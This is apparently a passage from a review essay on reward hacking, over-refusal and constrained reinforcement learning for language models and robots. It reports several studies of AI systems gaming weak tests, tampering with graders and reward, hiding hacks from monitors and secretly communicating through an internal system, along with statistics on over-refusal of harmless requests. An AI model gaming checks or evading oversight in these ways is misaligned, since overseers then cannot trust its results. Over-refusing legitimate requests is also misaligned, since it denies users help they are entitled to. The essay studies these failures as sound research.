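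If a reward treats all users alike, its average also doesn't show whether some groups are refused more often than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts in a test about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. These figures come from finished models, so they can't show whether stricter safety training widened the gap.

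Safety training may also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to harm. López-Ávila and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on short, formulaic refusals substantially weakened a model's reasoning. The Portuguese model's score on following precise instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2% after safety training, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 36 prompts, in which case the drop is two prompts. Its exam scores barely changed, but they were close to chance both before and after, so they are weak evidence that it kept its knowledge.

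### Reducing both errors at once

The simplest way to reduce over-refusal is to train the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, and added such pairs to the training data. On 1,539 new pairs, the refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% for harmless requests and from 91.88% to 87.72% for harmful ones. The model therefore refused about 443 fewer harmless requests, but it also failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones.

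The answers used for harmless requests also affect over-refusal. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside source with checked answers from the model itself, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest loss of safety. They also report the published results of ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains the same model on its own answers. ThinkSafe reduced unsafe answers on the three safety benchmarks from about 26% to an average of 5.6%, with an over-refusal rate of 1.2%.

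*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the model learning to associate certain cues in harmful training requests with refusing. Training on harmless requests with similar cues weakened this association, and the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark still fell from 84.55% to 9.70%. Harmless examples that resembled the cues less made the model safer but increased its refusals, so some of the trade-off remained.

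Another approach changes what the model does when it can't answer in full. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow. An earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same information. Its refusals depended on the apparent intent of the request, so people could get around them by rewording.

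The new training scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and multiplies the two:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Safe alternatives and clear explanations count as helpful even when they don't provide what the user asked for. With invented scores, four possible answers to a risky request might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
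| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detail, with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A bare refusal gets little reward, so training favors better answers. But the answer with the highest reward here breaks the rules slightly. The product reward penalizes violations but, unlike a budget, doesn't hold them to a set level.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and had people compare their answers to 2,000 prompts. Raters judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model. Raters also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers than the refusal model.

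A refusal count would miss whether the model had started giving vague answers to harmless questions, so Yuan and colleagues also had a model rate the helpfulness of safe answers on a four-point scale. Scores for harmless requests rose slightly. Scores for malicious requests rose by more than a point, but the scale favors the new training because a bare refusal gets the lowest score. On malicious requests, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model. A model that tries to give partial help can make mistakes that refusing would avoid. However, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

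*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes how the model responds to the requests it refuses, but not which requests it refuses.

### Limits on several scores

Helpfulness and harmlessness each combine several qualities, and designers may want to limit more than one score. A score can also stop being useful if training optimizes it too far. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this *over-optimization*. The model's score improves but no longer tracks what users want. For example, the model may learn to give long, confident answers that aren't more helpful.

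Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this using two scores for replies by GPT-2, a small language model they trained to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human ratings.

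When they trained on either score alone, quality rose at first and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaks the *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface for quality as a function of both scores, and its peak was not where each score was at its separate proxy point.

An invented formula shows how this can happen. Let x and y be the two scores, and let true quality be

$$V = 10x - x^2 + 10y - y^2 - xy.$$

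The best value of x or y is 5 when the other is zero. Setting both to 5 gives a quality of 25, the same as raising only one of them. The best pair is 3.33 and 3.33, with a quality of 33.3. The last term is negative because the two scores partly reward the same thing, so raising both to 5 overdoes it. If that term were +xy, raising one score would increase the benefit of raising the other, and the best value of both would be 10. Limits that are right when set separately can therefore be too loose or too strict together, much as the right penalty for collisions depended on whether damage had a penalty.

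Moskovitz and colleagues used the proxy points as constraints. Their best method trained the model to bring each score to its point and keep it there, while staying as close as possible to the original model. This gave better quality than ordinary training with fixed weights. Setting the points 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did finding the point for each score separately. The experiment is small, and designers need some access to the true objective to find the right points.

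Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reused the method with one learned reward model and a larger chatbot. They used a second, more capable reward model in place of human judgment. The constraint held the first reward model's score near its target, but the second's score kept changing. Many different answers can earn the same score, so a chatbot's score can stay steady while its answers change in ways the score doesn't measure.

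The researchers suggest that over-optimization comes largely from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the stronger model on 76% of comparisons when answers were within the range of that data, but on only 58% otherwise. The researchers' method, which discourages unfamiliar answers, received the highest scores from the stronger model.

A limit on harmful answers has the same weakness if it relies on a learned cost model. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test answers correctly. As the limit tightens, a chatbot can lower its recorded cost by giving safer answers or by giving answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Such wrongly scored answers may be one reason why, in experiments by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4 rated far fewer of a Safe RLHF model's answers safe than the cost model did,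 although GPT-4 and the cost model judged mostly different prompts.

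## What happened when known exploits were closed

A chatbot has found an exploit if it lowers its recorded cost by giving answers that the cost model misjudges. Developers who notice an exploit usually try to close it, either by changing the test so that it no longer works or by subtracting points whenever a monitor detects it. Closing an exploit resembles adding a constraint with a budget of zero for one kind of hack, while the hacks nobody has noticed remain unlisted harms. The model may then return to its task or switch to an exploit that is still open. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on which of these happens, mostly in language models that write programs.

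### Closing two exploits out of three

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) came closest to testing displacement directly. As in the test proposed earlier for simulated robots, they compared copies of one agent that differed only in what they were rewarded for, and recorded the harm that remained possible.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems, rewarding it for the share of tests its program passed. The tests had three known weaknesses, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests, hidden from training, checked whether the program worked. An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the weak tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

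At first the model improved at the real task. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12, while its score on the weak tests climbed to 0.86. The hack rate leveled off at about 0.65.

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40, the experimenters copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. Nobody told the model that anything had changed.

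| Reward after copying | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| All three exploits open (highest level in the original run) | about 0.65 |
| Only the first exploit open | 0.61 |
| Only the second exploit open | 0.54 |
| Only the third exploit open | 0.49 |
| Random reward | 0.04–0.07 |
| Complete tests | 0.03 |

Sixty steps after the change, 85–91% of hacks in each copy with one exploit open used that exploit. If the patches worked, the remaining hacks must have passed the weak tests in some other way.

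These numbers allow a rough estimate of the displacement ratio. Suppose that every hack in the original run used exactly one of the three exploits. Each exploit then accounted for about 0.22 of attempts on average, and closing two of them removed about 0.43. The third rose from 0.22 to an average of 0.55, an increase of 0.33. The ratio is therefore about 0.76, or roughly three new hacks for every four prevented. (This takes the rates for the patched copies to cover only hacks that used the open exploit, as the paper's wording suggests. If they cover all hacks, the ratio is about 0.6.)

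Including other kinds of hacks, the average total was about 0.62, compared with 0.65 in the original run. Total hacking therefore barely fell as long as one exploit stayed open. But it nearly disappeared under the complete tests, so closing one exploit does not necessarily lead to more hacking of other kinds.

The result fits Wang and Huang's prediction that an agent will neglect whatever its evaluation does not cover. It is strong evidence that displacement can happen, which is the weakest claim, but much weaker evidence about how often it happens, because the experimenters had made sure that another profitable exploit was available. The three exploits were close substitutes, and closing two of them probably reduced the model's reward very little.

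Another copy had all three exploits closed. The paper's text reports how well the model could still recognize exploits, but gives no hack rate for this copy. That rate would be especially informative, because any remaining hacks would have to use a weakness the experimenters did not know about.

To measure this, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. Two other language models graded the answers. At the time of copying, the model answered all three questions well for about 74% of the programs. The figure was 73% after training with all three exploits closed and 71% after training on the complete tests. Only training with random reward brought it back down towards an honest model's level of about 15%.

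After the model had trained for 80 steps on the complete tests, the experimenters gave one copy the original weak tests again. Its hack rate rose from 0.03 to 0.25 in 22 steps, while the original model had taken 164 steps to reach that level. The model had therefore stopped hacking without losing the knowledge it needed to hack. A fairer comparison would be a model trained on the complete tests from the beginning, since it would be equally experienced at programming but would never have learned to hack.

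In the copies with one exploit open, the model also became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began to use the exploit more. Developers who ask the model to explain exploits during training might get some warning of which exploit it will use more next, at least for exploits they know to ask about.

### Hardening tests without retraining

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much more encouraging result with finished models. Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and edit files, and some tasks offered shortcuts, such as copying an answer from one of the grader's files. Thaman then tested four ways of making the shortcuts harder to use, first separately and then together.

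| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomize intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| Remove files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and check output formats strictly | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed 83.2% of tasks before the changes and 82.8% afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In one case, a model had copied the answers from the grader's file. When that file was removed, it solved the task honestly.

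Thaman sorted exploits into six types, including tampering with the grader, skipping required steps and reading leaked answers. However, he reports only the total exploit rate after hardening. One type could have become more common while the others became rarer, although no type can have occurred in more than roughly 0.8% of runs after hardening.

The reductions from the four measures applied separately add up to 8.5 percentage points, while the four together achieved a reduction of 5.7. If models had mostly switched to another exploit whenever one was blocked, each measure would have achieved little alone, and the combined reduction would have been far larger than the sum of the separate ones. The measures evidently overlap, which could hide some switching, but the pattern is very different from the one Beigi and colleagues found.

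A shift to exploits that Thaman's software could not detect is harder to rule out. The software classified runs using rules written for known kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 runs that it had not flagged and found no missed exploits. But if 2% of unflagged runs had contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would have included none of those runs more than a third of the time.

The larger limitation is that nobody retrained these models. A model that found one shortcut blocked could look for another during the same task, but it could not learn from thousands of attempts which shortcuts still earned reward. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model moved to the open exploit over dozens of training steps. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective unless evaluators keep improving it as models improve.

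His study is therefore evidence against the claim that harm is conserved, at least among the exploits he could detect. It also shows that a finished model doesn't automatically switch to another exploit when one is closed, but it can't show how often displacement happens during training.

Thaman also tested what happens when honest work becomes harder and the shortcuts stay the same. His changes included larger data sets, tighter time and memory limits, and stricter output rules. Honest solutions took a median of 23 commands instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had never used an exploit on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder ones, although increases that small could be due to chance for any single model.

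This suggests another way a stricter limit could cause displacement. A program that has to run in less memory takes more work to write, which makes cheating more attractive, even if the limit has nothing to do with cheating. Thaman changed several things at once, so his results don't show how much of the rise came from the tighter limits.

### A new penalty for each new habit

Both of those studies closed a fixed list of exploits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead kept adding to theirs during training. They trained a language model to write replies as a counselor, using a reward model that predicts which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 sampled replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and could add one new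 penalty. A third model checked every reply, and training subtracted 0.5 points for each penalized habit it found. A penalty expired once none of the sampled replies triggered it.

The habits included asking several questions at once, explaining psychology that the patient had not asked about, and opening with filler words. One such reply does little harm, but a counselor who writes every reply that way is tiresome and less useful. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to write short stories in the same way. They judged both models on outside benchmarks, which rate counseling conversations from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100. These are averages for late in training:

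| Task | Training | Reward model's score | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.39 |
| Counseling | With penalties | 0.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 12.19 | 56.0 |
| Stories | With penalties | 10.93 | 60.8 |

Training with penalties lowered both models' scores from the reward model and raised their benchmark scores. Part of the gain came from avoiding a late decline. The counseling model trained without penalties reached 3.69 before it got worse, so stopping its training early would have captured about two thirds of the improvement. Two other judges that rated the same counseling conversations also preferred the model trained with penalties.

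The counseling run produced 20 penalties, 11 in the first 100 steps and 9 in the next 100, so new habits kept appearing at nearly the same rate. In the story task, 11 of the 15 penalties appeared in the first half. The list of active penalties tended to grow, because the most common habits never quite disappeared and their penalties never expired.

The model trained without penalties had the same new habits as the model trained with them, and had them more often, so the steady stream of new habits doesn't show displacement. When Baldo and colleagues checked its replies against all 20 descriptions, they found an average of more than four of the habits per reply, compared with fewer than two for the model trained with penalties. The reward model was encouraging these habits anyway, and the penalties reduced them.

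Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost nothing to about 60%. With penalties, it grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it. The earlier penalties seem to have neither encouraged nor discouraged this habit, so its displacement ratio was close to zero.

Later habits in the counseling run also tended to be rarer, and many vanished within a few steps of being penalized, as one would expect if each ban leaves a less rewarding loophole than the last. However, the count of habits per reply includes only those the second model detected. The benchmark is a better check on habits it missed, and the model trained with penalties scored higher on all of the benchmark's five criteria. If the penalties had merely moved the harm elsewhere, those scores should not have improved.

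Baldo and colleagues found stronger signs of displacement when they tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the roughly 30,000 examples that had trained the original reward model. In each new pair, the better reply had none of the known habits and the worse one had at least one. They then trained a new counselor on the repaired version. The counselor's benchmark score rose and then fell again as the reward model's score kept climbing, and most of the habits it developed differed from the first set.

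This suggests that correcting the known errors led the counselor to exploit others. But two runs with the same reward model might also produce different lists of habits, since training and the search for habits both involve chance. Baldo and colleagues don't report a repeat run that would show how much the lists vary. They also don't compare how common the new habits were before and after the reward model was corrected, which a displacement ratio would require. The result supports the claim that displacement can happen, but less firmly than Beigi and colleagues' experiment does. Baldo and colleagues' experiment is more realistic in one respect, because nobody had planted the second set of exploits.

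### Penalties that cover every exploit

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model had no unpenalized exploit to move to. It had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It returned its solution and the file that checked the solution, so it could cheat by altering the check or the puzzle. It could pass the check by cheating only if it improperly changed one of the files, and a simple comparison could detect any such change.

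Before reinforcement learning, the experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's cheating rate from almost zero to 96%. To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty p from the reward for cheating:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model solves the puzzle and passes the check,}\\ 1-p & \text{if it passes the check by cheating,}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails the check.} \end{cases}$$

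Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all held the cheating rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model's real success rate recovered and continued to improve.

The formula helps explain why the size of the penalty, p, matters. If the model has probability q of solving a puzzle, an honest attempt earns q on average and cheating earns 1 − p, so honesty earns more when q is greater than 1 − p. With a penalty of 0.25, the model needs more than a 75% chance of solving the puzzle, but with a penalty of 0.75, more than 25% is enough. At any of these penalties, cheating on the hardest puzzles still earns more than failing them.

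Instructing the model not to tamper with the check reduced cheating faster but damaged its real performance. With the stricter wording, its success rate fell to zero, much as some robots met their cost limit by standing still. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested the penalized models on two ordinary programming benchmarks. There the models mostly cheated in a different way, by writing the answers to the visible tests directly into their programs. Nobody had penalized this, yet it became less common as the penalty in the puzzle task increased, so the displacement ratio was negative. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on the other.

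A language model did the counting, and its agreement with human raters was only moderate for some models. The 15% was also well above the model's 3% on that benchmark before any of this training. Still, the large drop suggests that a model can learn a general tendency to cheat or not to cheat. If so, closing one exploit can reduce the use of others on different tasks, even if the model would switch to another exploit within the same task.

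Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes training a model on 80 real training environments with known exploits. (An environment is a task together with the software that runs and scores it.) In simulated tests, the resulting model was willing to attack outside computer systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several released models. Leaving exploits open thus seems to have increased other harms, and closing them may reduce those harms. A comparison with a model trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would have shown more clearly how much the exploits contributed.

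Penalizing what a monitor can see may also teach a model to hide its hacking, as Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack*.

### Keeping up with new exploits

Outside planned experiments, developers have to find exploits before they can close them, and several laboratories described this as a race in 2026. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, in some programming environments, could look up the published solution to a bug instead of fixing it. The developers had blocked one known way of doing this, but later in training the model found many new ones. The team then blocked a whole class of commands that could retrieve the solutions and, after reading samples of the model's work, concluded that this had effectively eliminated the problem.

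The narrow fix shifted optimization to new exploits, and the broader fix apparently stopped this. The new exploits all had the same aim, so one rule could cover them. Writing a single rule against exploits with different aims would be harder.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that agents often escalate when developers close one way of cheating. Much of his evidence comes from different models on different tests, so it doesn't show how any one model behaved before and after a fix. He does report one before-and-after case, in which OpenAI models in training spent more than two months misusing an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another. OpenAI discovered this in July 2026, withdrew the models' access and repaired the flaws. Days after training resumed, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. This is displacement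 in a real training run, but a single case can't show how common it is.

Other developers look for exploits before training begins. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had an agent search each environment for weaknesses. It found many exploits that they had not seen in training and that their existing fixes did not cover. They used its findings to improve the fixes and ran the agent again. Such a search shows how many exploits remain after the known ones are closed, but not whether a model in training would find and use them.

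Anthropic describes a similar problem on a larger scale. By spring 2026, its staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them, and reward hacks and configuration errors "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April, the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and reward hacking, and restored those only after repairs. Some faulty environments still stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

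A few months earlier, in February, Anthropic found that a model was filling its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. The added reward had created a new exploit, whereas closing an old exploit might have driven the model to one that already existed.

In a later review of security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Its researchers state in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the industry has no general solution. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team found through experiments that well-targeted checks suppress reward hacking and improve real performance, but concluded that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model becomes more capable.

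These statements are good evidence that new exploits keep appearing, but much weaker evidence that closing old exploits *causes* new ones to appear. Over the same period, models were becoming more capable and training on more environments, and either change could produce new exploits even if nobody had closed any. To separate the causes, a laboratory could copy a model in the middle of training, as Beigi and colleagues did, close the known exploits for only one copy, and count all other exploits in both copies.

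## How complete a set of constraints has to be

Developers who close exploits one at a time and designers who list harms both need a way to tell when they have covered enough. They could aim for *full coverage*, limiting every harm that people care about. They could settle for covering the *profitable harms*, the ones that could help the agent earn more reward. Or they could add a *catch-all limit*, a general restriction meant to curb harms the list leaves out.

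### What each standard guarantees

Full coverage rules out displacement by definition, because no harm is unlisted. A listed harm can still rise until it reaches its own limit. Suppose the three-policy robot may cause at most 4 collisions and 2.5 units of damage per shift. It drives fast on the pavement and damages nothing. If the designers cut the collision limit to 2.5, it spends half its shifts crossing gardens, and damage rises from 0 to 2.5. Tightening the collision limit further can't raise damage any higher. So full coverage caps each harm, provided that the recorded costs are accurate and training finds a policy within the limits.

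The list of constraints can be shorter if it only has to cover profitable harms, meaning those that occur under at least one best policy for some setting of the limits. A robot that throws parcels into the river loses reward however strict its other limits are, so nobody needs a rule against it. Harms of neglect are often profitable, because stopping to rescue someone takes time. If every profitable harm has a limit, an agent that finds a best policy never causes an unlisted harm. But trained agents often fall short of the best policy, and they may cause harms that gain them nothing.

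A catch-all limit prevents harm only to the extent that the quantity it restricts tracks that harm. Attainable utility preservation is one such limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a much stricter one, which holds every omitted attribute at its starting value.

### A task where the cost covers every way to cheat

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a task small enough to prove that the set of constraints is complete. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. It is supposed to vacuum up the dirt and carry it to a bin, one unit at a time, but it can also cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot's proxy reward is the increase in that count. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

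Let D be the number of units the robot delivers, C the number it covers, and A the number it abandons, meaning that it is still carrying them when the episode ends. Each of these removes one dirty cell from the sensor's view. The cost counts covering and abandoning, so

$$\text{proxy} = D + C + A, \qquad \text{true} = D, \qquad \text{cost} = C + A,$$

and therefore proxy = true + cost, exactly, in every episode. If the designers cap the cost at K, the true reward is at least the proxy reward minus K.

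Now leave abandonment out of the cost, so that it counts only C. The true reward is then

$$\text{true} = \text{proxy} - C - A \;\ge\; \text{proxy} - K - A,$$

and the old guarantee fails whenever C = K and A > 0. With K = 0, a robot that picks up one unit and wanders off has a proxy reward of 1, a recorded cost of 0 and a true reward of 0, when the guarantee promised at least 1.

The error here is never more than one unit, because the robot has to deliver one load before it can pick up the next. If it could carry four units, a ban on covering could lead it to pick up all the dirt and never visit the bin. Compared with a robot that covered all four units, it would cover four fewer and abandon four more, a displacement ratio of 1. The cost function would have to count every abandoned unit to restore the guarantee.

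The identity includes only dirt, so it doesn't account for a vase the robot knocks over on its way to the bin. A robot that does nothing also satisfies it, because all three terms are zero.

In the experiment, a robot trained without the penalty covered two units and delivered none. Its final sensor count suggests it also cleared a third cell, which the paper's check of the identity leaves out. A robot trained with a penalty of 2 points per unit of cost covered none and delivered two of the four. Osei describes this second policy as free of abandonment, but it covered nothing and still recorded a cost of 1, so it must have ended the episode carrying a unit. The fourth unit stayed on the floor.

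The penalty alone does not explain the penalized robot's higher true reward. That robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalized robot. Apparently the penalty was not enough by itself to get the robot to learn the long route to the bin. Osei trained on a single layout with a fixed penalty, so the experiment did not test how the robot would do on other layouts or under a hard cap.

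### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Osei's proxy is a bad one when the robot can use any policy, but restricting the robot to policies with zero cost makes the proxy equal to the true reward, so the robot can't raise one at the expense of the other. Skalse and colleagues studied more generally how the set of available policies determines whether a proxy is hackable, meaning that it ranks some pair of policies the opposite way from the true reward.

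When agents can randomize freely, an unhackable proxy has to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, unless the proxy or the true reward is constant. The same holds for any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means a policy and every slight variation of its action probabilities. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid this result, because both sets still contain open sets.

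An ordinary budget doesn't help either. If one policy stays strictly below the limit, so do slight variations of it, and the theorem applies. Suppose Osei's robot is allowed an average cost of up to 1. A policy that delivers one unit and covers another has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1. A policy that delivers either one unit or two, with equal probability, averages 1.5 on both. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the second cleans more on average. A complete ban on covering and abandoning removes the first policy, and the two rewards agree on every remaining policy.

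Skalse and colleagues found that any finite set of policies has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, which is that the policies' visiting frequencies must not all lie on one line. If a robot can only take the high street, take the back lane or toss a coin to choose between them, any reward ranks these three options in one order, in the reverse order or all equal. Two non-constant rewards must then agree completely or disagree completely. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with a learned model of the world, and shows that a finite set of policies does not give the same guarantee for them.

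Knowing that such a proxy exists doesn't tell designers how to write it down. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more practical result. It proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of only two policies, the proxy's own best policy and a reference policy. The guarantee is narrow, but it covers the comparison someone needs when deciding which of the two to deploy.

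*Correlated Proxies* calls the original definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues partly agree. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but nobody needs to worry that training will find that policy. The test therefore gives strong evidence of safety when a proxy passes but only weak evidence of danger when it fails. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking means limiting the available policies, limiting the optimization, or not optimizing a reward at all.

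### Wrong prices on a complete list

Designers who penalize every harm can still go wrong if they set the relative sizes of the penalties badly. When people minded collisions and damage equally, penalizing only collisions sent the three-policy robot across the gardens, its worst option. Adding a small penalty for damage doesn't prevent this. At 1 point per collision and 0.1 per unit of damage, crossing the gardens still scores highest at 6.5, compared with 6 for driving fast on the pavement and 4 for driving slowly.

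Cross and colleagues prove a general version in a model where people value a list of attributes, and more of each is better. The agent's objective also increases with every attribute on the list, but it may trade them off at different rates. The agent therefore steers towards a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. When the attributes can't grow without limit, the outcome can be as bad by human standards as the worst such state, but no worse.

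Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It could spend its budget on the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. As an invented numerical example, let m measure meals and q satisfaction, with m² + q² ≤ 100, and let people value m + q. The best outcome is about 7.07 of each, which totals 14.1. The worst outcome that a complete but wrongly weighted objective can produce is 10 of one and none of the other, which totals 10.

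If the designers also set a lower limit of 6 on each, the worst the agent can do is 8 of one and 6 of the other, which totals 14. The designers then lose only about 1% of the value even if they get the weights badly wrong. They still need to know roughly where to set the limits, since requiring 7.5 of each would be impossible.

Like their railway example, the theorem does not show how likely training is to produce such an objective. The worst possible outcome for people also requires a set of options that Cross and colleagues describe as not very natural.

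### Asking which changes are allowed

An agent could fill gaps in its list of constraints by asking a person. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a robot's surroundings into those the robot may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The robot treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden until a person permits the change. This catch-all limit can hurt the robot's performance, so the robot needs to choose its questions well.

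In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. It first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and finds that the quickest path dirties a carpet. It then plans with the carpet forbidden, and finds a path that moves a box and opens a door. It keeps forbidding combinations of the features found so far until it finds no new features. It ends with four worth asking about: the carpet, two boxes and one door. It leaves out a third box and another door because no best plan would change them. A shortcut lets the robot skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four.

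If the robot may ask only one question about a few features, it picks the one with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most reward it could lose, under the least favorable answers, compared with asking a different question of the same size. In 1,500 random ten-carpet layouts, the method found questions as good as those from exhaustive search and scaled better to longer questions. The robot stays safe even if it asks a bad question and loses reward, because anything it didn't ask about stays forbidden. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* extends the approach to robots that start with no policy they know to be safe.

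This search comes close to a method for listing the harms that increase reward, but it treats every feature as either unrestricted or forbidden. It would miss the harm to the gardens in the three-policy robot example. The robot drives fast on the pavement when collisions are unrestricted and slowly when they are forbidden. It crosses the gardens only at collision budgets between those extremes, so designers who use budgets have to search the intermediate ones too.

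The robot also can't ask about something its model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model includes no reason to avoid this. If some features change on their own, requiring them to match their starting state may give the robot a reason to interfere, as the penalty on changed cells did in SafeLife.

### Learning limits from demonstrations

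People often find it easier to show safe behavior than to define it, so several methods infer constraints from expert demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that the usual approach is to look for the smallest set that explains them.

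That choice is risky when designers plan to tighten a limit later. Suppose an expert driver works under the three-policy robot's loosest limit, 4 collisions per shift. The driver would avoid the gardens even if they were allowed, because driving fast on the pavement earns 10 points and driving through the gardens earns only 8. The smallest set of constraints that explains this behavior therefore leaves the gardens open, and when the designers cut the collision limit to 1, the robot drives through the gardens. Demonstrations reveal only the constraints that were binding on the demonstrator, while displacement tends to involve a harm that becomes worthwhile only after another limit has tightened.

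Papadopoulos and Vouros avoid inferring explicit constraints. Their method, SafeQIL, estimates how much each situation resembles the demonstrated ones and lowers the expected value of unfamiliar situations. It would be wary of the gardens, but also of any harmless street that the expert never used. They collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, all with zero cost, and compared SafeQIL with other methods, including VICRL, which infers constraints explicitly. Each entry gives the reward and then the cost:

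| Task | No constraints | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circling | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Pushing a box | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on every task, but it never came close to the human demonstrators' zero cost, and on three tasks it also got less reward than they did. The standard cost for the goal task leaves out the vase. A person steering the robot may well avoid the vase anyway, so learning from demonstrations might protect it, but the experiment recorded only the standard cost.

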